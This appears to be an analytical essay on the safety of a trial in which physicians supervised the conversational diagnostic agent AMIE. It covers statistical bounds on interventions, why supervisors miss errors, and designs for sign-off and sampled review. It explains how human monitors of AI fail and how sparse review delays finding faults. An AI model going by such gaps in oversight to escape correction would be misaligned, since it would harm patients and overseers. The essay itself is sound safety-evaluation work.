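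The table shows how much the result depends on these choices. Each 95% interval is the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well.

| What counts as an intervention | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety stops as reported | 0 of 100 | 0% | 0% to 3.6% |
| The emergency question, treated as a stop | 1 of 100 | 1% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| The two exclusions | 2 of 114 | 1.8% | 0.2% to 6.2% |
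| The preprint's three remarks | 3 of 100 | 3% | 0.6% to 8.5% |
| The three remarks and the two exclusions | 5 of 114 | 4.4% | 1.4% to 9.9% |
| The journal version's corrections and additions, at most | 6 of 100 | 6% | 2.2% to 12.6% |
| Those six and the two exclusions | 8 of 114 | 7% | 3.1% to 13.4% |

The last row is probably the best estimate of how often a physician did something that AMIE could not have done. The rate is low and includes some remarks that may not have mattered. But at that rate, a clinic with 1,452 urgent visits in eight months would have about 100 such chats.

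### The highest rate that fits zero stops

As in the ten-patient pilot, if a share *p* of conversations warrant a stop and supervisors notice every one, the chance of no stops in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 100 conversations, 0.05^(1/100) is about 0.970, so the bound is about 3%. If the true rate were higher than that, a trial of this size would end without a stop less than one time in 20. Dividing 3 by the number of conversations gives nearly the same answer, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. (The first row of the table above has 3.6% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.)

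The 3% figure is an upper bound, and the true rate may well be far lower, but the trial cannot distinguish a rate of 2% from a rate of 1 in 10,000 with any confidence. The clinic's 1,452 urgent visits would have included about 43 conversations that warranted a stop at a rate of 3%, and one or two at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

Supervisors also may not notice every hazard. If they notice a share *d* of hazards, they stop conversations at a rate of *d* × *p*, so the bound on *p* has to be divided by *d*. A hypothetical detection rate of 60% would raise the bound for 100 conversations from 3% to about 5%.

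| Conversations without a stop | Upper bound if supervisors notice every hazard | Upper bound if they notice 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 38 (patients who gave their age as 50 or older) | 7.6% | 12.6% |
| 50 (each of the two models) | 5.8% | 9.7% |
| 100 (all completed chats) | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.50% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.17% |

The row for 50 conversations matters because the trial switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Flash halfway through. If the two models are equally safe, their results can be combined and the 3% bound applies. A clinic that planned to install Flash and did not want to assume this would have only the 50 later conversations to rely on, which give a bound of 5.8%.

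The bound is also weaker for any particular group of patients. Only 38 people gave their age as 50 or older, so the bound for them is 7.6%. The trial provides almost no evidence about rarer groups. If five of the 100 patients took blood thinners (an invented number), zero stops among them would rule out only stop rates above 45%.

Showing that fewer than 1 conversation in 1,000 warrants a stop would take about 3,000 conversations with no stops. A single stop would raise the number needed to about 4,700. At the Boston trial's pace of 100 conversations in eight months, 3,000 would take 20 years. If every urgent patient at the clinic took part, it would take less than a year and a half, so the obstacles are the number of patients per site and the cost of the supervising physicians.

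Brodeur and colleagues based the number of patients on the clinic's volume and the size of earlier studies with actors, and they consider it adequate for measuring safety. It was large enough to reveal common dangers. If 5% of chats had warranted a stop, 100 chats would have had a 99% chance of including at least one. But if the rate had been 1 in 1,000, the chance would have been under 10%. Many of the errors that worry physicians most, such as missing a heart attack in a patient who seems to have indigestion, would be rare in a screened group like this one.

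### Would an unwatched patient have come to harm?

A count of interventions gives the same weight to a wrong date and a missed heart attack. An agent that needs ten date corrections in 100 chats is probably closer to ready for unsupervised use than one that needs a single intervention to prevent serious harm. It therefore helps to assess whether each intervention prevented harm to the patient. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025) draws a similar distinction for AI-written medical summaries, looking at clinical safety as well as how often the models make things up.

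An error that was harmless in one case may harm the next patient, so the table below grades each event on both actual and potential harm. The grades are judgements based on short descriptions, and someone with the transcripts might change them.

| Event | Likely harm to this patient if nobody had been watching | Harm the same problem could do to another patient |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor asked questions to rule out an emergency | None, because there was no emergency | Severe |
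| Supervisor clarified when to seek emergency care | None, unless the patient got worse before the visit | Severe, but only in the few who get worse |
| AMIE put a past operation in the future | Probably none, because the patient knew the date | Slight for most complaints, serious for a complication of surgery |
| AMIE listed a possible cancer | Anxiety, perhaps more than with a debrief | Anxiety, which may be worth it if the cancer is real |
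| A patient raised a mental-health problem | Unknown | Severe if the patient is in crisis |

The emergency question is the most important of the preprint's three remarks. AMIE may have failed to ask something that any internist would ask, which would be a serious gap in its questioning and would mean this patient was safe only by luck. Or AMIE may have asked and received a vague answer, and the supervisor may simply have wanted to be sure. Brodeur and colleagues could settle this by publishing the exchange with identifying details removed.

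Remarks like this one are useful because they are much more common than the harm they might prevent. Suppose AMIE leaves out an important question in 1 chat in 100, and 1 in 50 of those patients has the emergency. Harm would then be possible in only 1 chat in 5,000. A trial of 100 patients would probably include one remark about a missing question and no patient harmed by the omission. Researchers who record only the stops would lose most of their evidence about rare dangers.

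The missing advice about when to seek emergency care was a smaller problem, and the trial's design may have caused it, since AMIE was supposed to suggest next steps only if the patient asked. A standard paragraph at the end of every chat, listing the changes for which a patient should go to hospital, would fix most of this without involving a physician.

The mistake about the surgery date may have a simple cause too. Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data ended in January 2025, and the chats took place between April and November. A language model that isn't given today's date can treat any date after its training data ends as being in the future. If that is what happened, AMIE could make the same mistake with anyone who had recently had an operation, and the date matters most for those patients. Developers could easily give the model the current date at the start of each chat, but they would have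 to check that this fixes the problem.

Developers could probably fix the problems behind two of the three remarks with a few lines of text. The emergency question is harder, because no short instruction specifies when a patient's answer is not good enough. The journal version's other three additions could change this assessment if any of them concerned a dangerous omission.

In the cancer case, unlike the others, the harm happened even though a physician was watching. The supervisor could not stop the patient from reading the word "cancer", and the debrief did not remove all of the anxiety. Live supervision is therefore a weak safeguard against this kind of harm, even when AMIE is right to list the illness.

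Supervisors also had little chance of catching another kind of possible error, a diagnosis missing from AMIE's list. The list left out the final diagnosis in 10 of the 98 cases. None of the three remarks in the preprint was about a missing diagnosis, which is not surprising, because the panel did not settle the final diagnoses until eight weeks after the visit. A missing diagnosis does little harm if the illness is mild and the patient sees the PCP within days, but it could do a lot if the illness is serious and the patient cancels the appointment because of the list. In the main text, Brodeur and colleagues do not grade the ten cases by how serious the missed illness was. The three internists on the panel had already read these patients' charts, so grading the cases would take little extra work, and it would probably reveal more about AMIE's safety than the count of stops.

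### Patients who knew that a doctor was watching

Brodeur and colleagues warn that some of AMIE's good performance may come from the Hawthorne effect, as patients who knew a physician was watching may have held back from challenging AMIE with things they had read online.

This could matter a good deal, because language models have often gone along with false medical information. Medical Economics (2025) reports that researchers gave six models written cases containing invented syndromes and laboratory tests. Without safeguards, the models hallucinated in 50% to 82.7% of cases, often by explaining the invented condition in confident detail. These were older models, including GPT-4o, and newer ones probably do better. The cases were also designed to mislead. Few patients try to do that, but they can mislead a chatbot unintentionally. For example, someone who has read that her tiredness is "adrenal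 fatigue", which is not a recognised diagnosis, may ask AMIE which supplements to take for it. If patients in Boston kept such theories to themselves because a doctor was listening, the trial was easier for AMIE than ordinary use would be.

Being watched may also have made two of the stop criteria less likely to be met. A patient who reads something frightening may stay calmer knowing that a physician is on the call and will speak to them in a few minutes. A bored or annoyed patient may be reluctant to ask to stop when a doctor has set aside time for the session and the patient is being paid by the researchers to take part. People often abandon chatbots, so the setting probably helps explain why no requests to stop were recorded.

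Supervision could also have made AMIE's task harder, because patients may have left out embarrassing facts knowing that a doctor from their own hospital could read them. But two patients did bring up pregnancy and mental health in the chat, so the supervisor's presence did not prevent all sensitive disclosures. On balance, supervision probably reduced the number of stops, though the trial's data can't be used to estimate by how much.

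Researchers could study part of this without leaving any patient unsupervised. They could take the existing transcripts, add a message in which the patient insists on a false theory or asks about a supplement, and have physicians judge AMIE's reply. This would show how AMIE responds to such messages, though not how often real patients write them.

### How far the claim of safety goes

The researchers' other main caution is that screening had left mostly low-risk patients, so the 3% bound applies only to patients like these. Suppose that 1% of chats with screened patients warrant a stop, compared with 20% of chats with patients who have an emergency. If one unscreened patient in 20 had an emergency, the overall rate would be 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 2%. Removing the screening would double the rate even though AMIE had not changed. (All of these rates are invented.)

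These cautions weaken some of the preprint's claims more than others. Its conclusion calls the use of AMIE for this task "feasible and conversationally safe", and ties this to safety protocols with real-time human oversight. That is mostly fair as a statement about AMIE and a supervising physician together. One hundred patients completed a chat, supervisors stepped in with a few words when they thought it necessary, and the only harm a PCP recorded was one patient's anxiety.

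The supervisor who asked about a possible emergency was clearly concerned about potential clinical harm, so the discussion section goes too far when it infers from the lack of stops that AMIE raised no such concern. The same section describes the trial as evidence that conversational AI "can be safe" for patients with most urgent care complaints. The word "can" makes this hard to dispute, but a reader could easily take it to mean that AMIE is safe for such patients. The trial does not establish that, because it cannot rule out a rate of one dangerous chat in every 34.

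Brodeur and colleagues also report that physicians rated AMIE's management plans and the PCPs' plans about equally safe, with no significant difference (p = 1.0). This is encouraging, but a comparison of 98 cases can miss a difference in rare, dangerous recommendations. The patients also never saw AMIE's plans, so the ratings do not show what would have happened if patients had followed them.

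## How reliably watching clinicians notice errors

Supervisors can act only on hazards they notice, so the number of interventions in a trial depends on their detection rate (the share of hazards they notice) as well as on the agent. If an agent produced a hazard in 1% of its conversations and supervisors noticed every one, they would intervene in one conversation in 100. They would intervene just as often with an agent that produced a hazard in 4% of its conversations if they noticed only a quarter of them, so the number of interventions alone does not show which agent is safer.

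The detection rate may also fall as the agent improves, because people watch less closely when nothing goes wrong. In an invented example, an update cuts the hazards in 1,000 conversations from 40 to 20, but the supervisors relax and notice 50% of them instead of 75%. Interventions fall from 30 to 10, so the agent looks three times as safe, but patients still face ten uncaught hazards, the same number as before the update.

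Brodeur and colleagues do not report what share of errors the Boston supervisors noticed, so evidence on this has to come from studies of clinicians doing other kinds of checking and from physicians' later ratings of the trial's transcripts.

### Lapsed attention, automation bias and missing information

A supervisor whose attention has lapsed will miss a dangerous message. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Within half an hour, they were missing more of them. Medical interviews are more interesting than that task, and the Boston supervisors averaged only about fourteen conversations each over eight months, so they had little time to get bored with the job overall. Their attention was more likely to lapse within a session, because they mostly watched and had to wait while slow typists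 wrote their answers. A physician who checks email during those waits can easily miss a message. The longest sessions were often with older patients, who are also more likely to have a serious illness.

A supervisor with automation bias reads the system's message but accepts it too readily because the system has been right so far. Suppose AMIE attributes a patient's tiredness to poor sleep and explains this well. A physician running the interview might have asked about black stools, which can be a sign of internal bleeding, but the same physician watching AMIE may find the explanation good enough. AMIE gives its list of possible diagnoses after a long run of sensible questions, when the supervisor has the most reason to trust it.

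Even an attentive, sceptical supervisor can miss an error if they lack a key fact. For example, a man with new back pain might have forgotten that a scan two years ago found a swollen aorta, the main artery from the heart, though his chart mentions it. AMIE suggests a strained muscle, which fits everything he has typed, and the supervisor agrees, but his aorta may be about to burst. In Boston, AMIE had no access to health records, and the published description of the supervisor's role mentions the video call and the shared screen but not the patient's chart.

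These failures need different remedies. Breaks and shorter sessions should help with attention, but they would not help the man with the aortic problem, who needs a supervisor who has spent two minutes reading his chart. To counter automation bias, the supervisor could write down a few likely diagnoses, and the most dangerous one, before AMIE presents its list.

### Experiments on clinicians who check AI output

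*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a 2026 trial in a children's emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have discharge papers assembled from standard templates or drafted by a language model. Doctors checked and approved the drafts. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of whom had AI drafts, and doctors edited 48 of those drafts.

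Doctors removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements that the model had added (82%), but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly (27%). With so few errors, the true rates could be anywhere from 60% to 95% for the additions and from 11% to 50% for the abbreviations. Even so, doctors seem much better at spotting unsupported claims than plausible misreadings of genuine information. Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the final records as seriously consequential.

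These doctors had advantages over a Boston supervisor. They could reread a finished draft and compare it with the chart, and no family would see it until they approved it. A supervisor reads each message at the same moment as the patient, then has to follow the next one. But an emergency doctor usually has other patients waiting, while the supervisor had only one. The 27% is therefore a reason to doubt that having a physician present brings most subtle errors to light, though it is not an estimate for live supervision.

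Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, studied whether physicians would notice that an AI system was repeatedly wrong. They recruited physicians online, and 223 remained after exclusions. Each physician saw a series of fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and the rest as less sensitive. The physician chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug was equally effective in both groups.

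In the first experiment, 105 physicians each saw 60 patients, and 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others. Had the patients been real, about 22 in every 100 of the others would have stayed ill because they weren't given the drug, compared with about five in every 100 "highly sensitive" patients. The correct rating of the drug's effectiveness was 50 out of 100 for both groups, but the physicians rated it 69.5 for one group and 51 for the other.

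In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating for the drug was zero. The 118 physicians rated it 67.6 and 47.2. They noticed neither that the labels were wrong nor that the drug was useless. In the first experiment, physicians who thought well of AI were no more likely to be misled by the labels, so choosing sceptical supervisors may not help much.

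This task differed greatly from watching an interview, because there was no conversation and the physicians knew only each patient's label and outcome. Vinas and colleagues think the participants probably assumed that somebody had validated the system, and would have paid more attention to the evidence had they known it was experimental. The Boston supervisors knew AMIE was experimental, and their job was to look for mistakes. But the physicians in the experiments had immediate feedback on 60 patients, while a supervisor had about fourteen conversations and, as far as the protocol describes, no routine feedback on how the cases turned out. A supervisor would therefore find it even harder to discover that AMIE was regularly wrong about a particular complaint, such as stomach pain.

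*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan on how physicians respond to wrong diagnostic advice. The 44 physicians, who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three cases. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group looked at the advice.

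Physicians given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If that gap is an average over all six cases but came entirely from the three with errors, physicians given the flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on those three.

Automation bias explains only part of this loss. The trial had no group working without the chatbot, so a physician who recognized and ignored a wrong recommendation might still have scored lower just from lacking the good advice that the other group received. The physicians were also solving cases themselves, with time to look things up, whereas a supervisor judges someone else's interview as it happens.

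*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested whether seeing an AI assistant's wrong diagnosis makes physicians more likely to give it themselves. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The assistant listened to every consultation and produced diagnoses, but the physicians saw them only in some. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where it was shown and 38.8% where it was hidden. The 17-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

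The 38.8% is the more useful figure for judging supervision. These physicians could not have been following the assistant, because they never saw its suggestion, and yet they often made the same mistake. The researchers had chosen difficult cases, and a case that misleads an AI system will often mislead a doctor too. The assistant also did some good, since the right diagnosis appeared among the physicians' top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without. (Its maker, Medsys AI, is among the authors' affiliations.)

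Of these experiments, the Spanish one comes closest to live supervision because the AI's suggestions changed during the conversation. But its physicians asked their own questions, whereas a Boston supervisor normally saw only the answers to AMIE's questions. If AMIE was asking about the wrong illness, most of what the supervisor read was about that illness too.

A run of good advice can make later mistakes harder to catch. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced,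 accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

Supervisors late in the Boston trial had also seen a long run of good work. However, experience seems to give some protection, and all of the supervisors were board-certified.

Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, the trial of the history-taking agent PreA in China, compared notes by specialists who had received PreA's report with notes by those who had not. A computer classifier could hardly tell the two sets of notes apart, and they did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This suggests that the specialists were not simply copying the report. But the researchers did not test whether the specialists noticed errors, and the notes would look much alike anyway if the reports were mostly right. The specialists also questioned the patients themselves,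 which gave them an independent check that a silent supervisor does not have.

None of these studies measures how often a physician watching a live chat notices errors. The 60% detection rate used earlier to illustrate missed hazards lies between the two rates from the discharge trial. If physicians detected hazards at the lower of those rates, 27%, the 3% upper bound on dangerous conversations in Boston would rise to about 11%.

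### The later ratings of the Boston transcripts

Three internists provided a partial second check by rating each Boston conversation from its transcript, including how accurately AMIE had explained the relevant clinical information. The median accuracy rating was the highest possible in 93 of the 98 conversations and the second-highest in two, and three had no rating. No median was neutral or unfavorable, even though a supervisor had corrected AMIE about the date of a patient's operation.

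The ratings could have several innocent explanations. The raters may not have counted the date as clinical information, or may have thought one slip too small to affect the mark for a long conversation. They may also have missed it, since a reader who doesn't know the day of the chat cannot easily tell that an operation had already happened. If only one of the three noticed and gave a low mark, the median would not show it. A conversation can therefore contain a factual error that a supervisor thought worth correcting without receiving an unfavorable median rating for accuracy.

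The ratings make it unlikely that AMIE often gave plainly false medical information. They can't show whether a supervisor failed to stop a conversation that should have been stopped, mainly because nobody asked the raters to judge that. A single moment can require a stop, but the raters scored whole conversations. The accuracy question also covers only what AMIE wrote, so it doesn't capture questions AMIE failed to ask. The raters, like the supervisors, worked from the conversation, so neither group was well placed to spot a danger that appeared only in the chart.

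The internists also had a heavy workload. Three of the eight rated each of the 98 conversations, so each internist read about 37 transcripts and gave 17 main ratings per transcript, before moving on to the diagnoses and care plans. Attention can lapse during this kind of work as well.

The raters found some weaknesses that none of the supervisors' three remarks in the preprint clearly addresses. Their median rating was unfavorable for AMIE's questions about past illnesses in two conversations, family history in four and medication in one. The supervisors may have noticed these gaps and decided that the PCP could find the details in the chart, or may have filled them in during the debrief without recording it. They may also have overlooked them, because a question that was never asked doesn't appear on the screen.

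The two physicians who scored AMIE's diagnoses were better placed to find missed hazards because they read the transcripts alongside each patient's final diagnosis. They could also have judged whether the supervisor should have stepped in at any point in each case. Hindsight would make some warnings look more obvious than they were, so another physician who did not know the outcome should then judge the same passages.

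### Planting errors in simulated chats

The most direct way to measure a supervisor's detection rate is to have actors play patients, insert errors into some of the agent's messages and count how many errors the supervisor catches. The supervisor should know that errors may be planted but not when. If supervisors catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 66% to 90%.

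Researchers should report how often clinicians catch each kind of error, because the overall rate depends on the mix of errors. In the discharge trial, the doctors caught 24 of 44 errors (55%). If nine in ten of the errors had been wrong abbreviations, the same doctors would have caught only about 33%. For a dialogue agent, the planted errors should include false statements, missing questions, false reassurance, and some dangers visible only in an invented chart.

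Supervisors must also notice errors in time to correct them, and how much time they have depends on the patient's condition. Noticing bad advice about a rash during the debrief is soon enough, but if AMIE tells a patient with a stroke to rest, a supervisor who takes ten minutes to notice is too late.

Simulated tests of supervision are difficult to run because errors must be rare enough to be realistic. If every other chat contains one, supervisors will be far more alert than they would be in a clinic. With one error in every 20 chats, a test with 50 errors would need 1,000 simulated chats, or 500 physician-hours at half an hour per chat. Planting an error in every fifth chat would cut this to 125 hours, but would probably overstate how reliably supervisors notice errors in practice.

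### Comparing two reviewers

In trials with real patients, nobody knows the true number of hazards, and researchers cannot ethically plant any. Two people who look for problems separately can still help estimate it. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark the fish from one catch, put them back, and count the marked fish in the next catch.

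Suppose live supervisors flag six problems in a trial. Other physicians read the transcripts without knowing what the supervisors flagged, and they find eight. Four problems are on both lists. The live supervisors therefore caught four of the eight that the readers found, or half. If they caught half of all problems, and they caught six, there must have been about 12:

total problems = (6 × 8) / 4 = 12

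| | Transcript readers flagged it | Transcript readers missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live supervisors flagged it | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Live supervisors missed it | 4 | 2 (estimated) | 6 |
| Total | 8 | 4 | 12 |

The two groups found ten different problems between them, so the estimate implies two more that nobody found. The estimate is rough because there were only eight problems to check the supervisors against, and their true detection rate could be anywhere from 16% to 84%.

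The estimate also assumes independence, meaning that the readers are as likely to flag a problem the supervisor noticed as one the supervisor missed. This is often false, because some errors are obvious to everybody and others are hard for anybody to see. The discharge trial's figures show how much this can matter. If two reviewers each checked all 44 errors and caught 82% of one kind and 27% of the other, each would find 24, and on average about 16 would be on both lists. The formula would then estimate a total of about 35 errors and a detection rate of 68%, when the true figures are 44 and 55%.

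The assumption can also fail in the same direction for other reasons. Physicians from one hospital, with the same safety training, may miss the same errors, and AMIE's list may lead both to the same wrong conclusion. Both will miss a danger recorded only in the chart, so the estimate will omit it.

Some errors in the estimate make supervision look worse than it was. If a supervisor speaks up and the patient then types the right information, the transcript may no longer look wrong, so the reader may miss a problem that the supervisor caught. This reduces the overlap between the problems the two of them flag. False alarms also reduce it, because two physicians are less likely to agree on a danger that isn't there. A third physician should decide which flagged problems are real and whether two differently worded notes describe the same one.

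Researchers could have two supervisors watch the same live chat and record problems independently. Both would see the patient's pauses and deleted words, which a transcript leaves out. This doubles the physician time, and the supervisors need a rule for emergencies. A supervisor who sees a danger that the other has ignored could note the time, wait a few seconds and then speak. In a possible stroke, the supervisor should speak at once, even though this loses data.

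### Reading transcripts without knowing what the supervisor did

Blinded transcript review costs less and can begin after a trial has ended. For each of the agent's messages, the reader should record whether to continue, make a remark or stop the chat, without seeing any later messages. These judgments are much closer to the supervisor's decision than a score out of five for the whole conversation. Researchers should also include some transcripts with planted errors to find out how many of those errors the readers miss.

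Reading the transcripts again with the patients' charts would help show why supervisors miss hazards. If the reader finds a danger from the conversation alone, the live supervisor could have seen it too, and probably missed it through inattention or too much trust in the agent. If the danger appears only once the reader opens the chart, the supervisor needed more information. Brodeur and colleagues could do this with the Boston transcripts if a physician at the hospital matches them to the charts. If each reader spends 20 minutes per case, two readers would need about 67 hours in total for all 100 conversations.

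## Other forms of supervision and how supervision is reduced

Having a physician watch every chat is about the most expensive way to supervise an agent, and other projects have tried cheaper methods. The methods differ most in how much can reach a patient before a clinician sees it. In the strictest, the agent only asks questions, and a physician decides what the patient hears next. In the loosest, a patient can receive a prescription that no clinician ever reviews. The Boston study was in between, since the supervisor and the patient read AMIE's messages at the same time.

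### Physicians who see the advice first

Zeltzer and colleagues studied a virtual urgent care service run by Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles, that uses an AI system from the company K Health. Patients see only the system's questions before an online visit, during which a physician decides on treatment. Patients still have to wait for a physician, who must spend the usual length of a visit minus any time the intake saves.

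In their 2025 paper in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Zeltzer and colleagues compared the AI system's suggestions with the physicians' final decisions in 461 visits. The two agreed in about 57%, so the physicians did something different in roughly 200 visits. Not all of these differences were corrections of AI mistakes. Physicians who judged the cases afterwards rated the AI's recommendation optimal in 77% of visits and the treating physician's in 67%. They also rated the AI's advice potentially harmful slightly less often (2.8% against 4.6%). The researchers could not tell whether the treating physicians had read the suggestions. K Health paid for the study, which covered a few common kinds of complaint and left out cases where the system had low confidence.

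Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a stricter form of sign-off with patient actors. Their system, guardrailed AMIE, takes a history but must not give individual medical advice, which they define as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient. A second AI program checks every outgoing message and can rewrite it up to three times. Once the agent has enough information, it ends the chat and drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient with the diagnosis and next steps. A physician reads both beside the transcript and edits them, then either signs off the message or arranges to speak to the patient. The patient receives no diagnosis until then.

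The physicians signed off the message in 56 of 60 cases, sometimes after editing it, and chose a follow-up consultation in the other four. If only those four count as interventions, the intervention rate was about 7%. The rate depends heavily on whether edits count too, because the physicians thought that, on average, 40% of the sections they reviewed needed changes that were likely to matter clinically.

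Independent physicians compared the diagnoses before and after the edits and found that they had improved in about 7% of cases and worsened in 22%. A physician's change to an agent's draft is therefore weak evidence that the draft was wrong. However, some edits added missing advice about escalation, which could matter more than the order of a list of diagnoses.

Some individual medical advice also reached patients before a physician signed off. Independent raters found it in six of guardrailed AMIE's 60 chats (10%), even though a program checked each message. Human PCPs, who were also barred from giving such advice, gave it in 28% of their chats. Guardrailed AMIE covered 64% of the red-flag symptoms on the examiners' checklists, more than either group of human clinicians. But a physician reading the note later would have to notice which questions it hadn't asked and phone the patient for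 the answers.

Checking a case took about 60% of the time PCPs needed for a full text consultation in an earlier study. At that rate, a physician who could hold three consultations in an hour could sign off five cases. The time saved is fairly modest, but the physician can check cases at any time and does not have to wait while a patient types.

### Clinicians who read the replies afterwards

The French health insurer Alan runs a chat service where members can ask a doctor questions from 7 a.m. to midnight. *Conversational Medical AI* (2024) describes Mo, a language-model agent that Alan added to the service in summer 2024. Mo's replies went straight to the patient. A physician then rated each reply within 15 minutes and could step in, which is soon enough for most corrections but not in an emergency.

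In a three-week experiment, Mo handled 298 complete conversations, and general practitioners rated 95% of them good or excellent. About 15 conversations were rated lower, but a lower rating does not mean that a doctor intervened. Alan could meet the 15-minute limit because it already had doctors on duty for a service that handled more than 58,000 conversations in the first nine months of 2024, or roughly 210 a day. A clinic without such a service would have to staff one for 17 hours a day. Mo's results are also two years old, and models have improved so much since then that the 95% is a poor guide to how a current agent would perform.

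Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot, a mental-health chatbot, in a randomized trial published in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. Adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either got access to it for four weeks (106 people) or joined a waiting list (104). Staff monitored every reply after Therabot sent it and contacted participants when necessary. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice.

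The 15 safety contacts probably reflect how ill the participants were more than how well Therabot worked. The 13 corrections are better evidence about the chatbot, but participants had already read the faulty replies, and may have acted on them, before staff contacted them. Participants used Therabot for more than six hours each on average, so staff had over 600 hours of conversation to monitor. That is a heavy load, although reading a conversation is faster than sitting through it live.

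### Why the counts cannot be ranked

| System | What reaches the patient first | Delay before a clinician sees it | Clinician time | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual urgent care | Questions | Until the visit | Most of a visit | Different decision in about 200 of 461 visits |
| Guardrailed AMIE | Questions, and stray advice in 6 of 60 chats | Until the physician opens the case | About 60% of a text consultation | No sign-off in 4 of 60 cases |
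| AMIE in Boston | Every message | None | The whole chat and a debrief | 0 of 100 chats stopped |
| Mo | Every message | Up to 15 minutes | Rating every reply | About 15 of 298 chats rated below "good" |
| Therabot | Every message | Until staff read it | Monitoring every reply | 28 staff interventions, with 106 users |

The last column does not show that AMIE in Boston was the safest of the five or that the urgent care system was the most dangerous. The Cedars-Sinai physicians made their own treatment decisions, and two competent physicians often choose differently. The Boston supervisors were deciding whether to end a conversation, a much more drastic step than changing a prescription.

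The patients also differed. The Boston study excluded mental-health complaints, while everyone in the Therabot trial had a mental-health problem or a high risk of one. Vedadi and colleagues chose harder-than-average cases so that the physicians would have something to correct.

The Therabot and Boston figures are also in different units. Therabot's 28 interventions amount to about one for every four participants or one for every 23 hours of use, and the rate seems high by the first measure but low by the second. Each Boston patient had a single chat, so the rates per patient and per chat are the same.

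The effort of stepping in also affects the count. A physician who is checking a draft can change a sentence in seconds, without the patient knowing. Interrupting a live chat is awkward, and phoning a participant takes longer. If an agent wrote that a man's palpitations could come from a dangerous heart rhythm, a physician doing sign-off would probably soften the wording, and the message would still count as accepted. A Boston supervisor might leave it for the debrief, where nobody would count it. One of Mo's physicians might give it a lower rating, and Therabot's staff might contact the man to correct it. To compare the agents themselves, researchers would have to give transcripts from similar patients to the same reviewers, with one definition of a problem.

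### From every chat to a sample

A service that starts with live supervision can reduce it in stages. Physicians first stop watching chats live and read every transcript soon afterwards, and later they read only a sample. The table is based on 1,000 chats a month, ten minutes to read a transcript, and the same invented figure of half an hour per supervised session as before.

| Stage | Physician hours a month | What the physician can still do for a patient |
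|---|---|---|
| Live supervision of every chat | 500 | Correct the agent during the chat |
| Review of every transcript the next day | 167 | Call the patient back |
| Review of a 10% sample | 17 | Call back one patient in ten |

The first step frees 333 hours a month, and sampling frees another 150. If a careful review takes 20 minutes, however, sampling saves more time than the first step. With the first step alone, a physician still reviews every patient's case, but later. Once reviews are sampled, no physician sees nine in ten cases, and the reviews become a way to find faults in the agent for the benefit of later patients.

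A sample finds common faults quickly and rare ones very slowly. If the agent makes a particular error in a share *e* of chats, reviewers read a share *s* of the transcripts and they notice a share *d* of the errors they read, then on average they find the first one after this many chats:

chats until first discovery = 1 / (*e* × *s* × *d*)

Suppose that in 1 chat in 1,000 the agent tells someone on a blood thinner that ibuprofen is fine. With 1,000 chats a month, the error happens about once a month.

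| Review | Average time to first discovery | Patients given the bad advice by then | Time for a 95% chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every transcript | 1 month | 1 | 3 months |
| 10% sample | 10 months | 10 | 30 months |
| 10% sample, reviewers notice 60% | 17 months | 17 | 50 months |
| 5% sample | 20 months | 20 | 60 months |

With a 10% sample, about ten patients get the dangerous advice before a reviewer reads one of those chats. There is a fair chance that finding the fault takes more than two years, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model. Monthly review adds to the delay, since a transcript from the 2nd may sit unread until the 30th. The fault may be found sooner if a patient bleeds and someone connects the bleeding with the chat.

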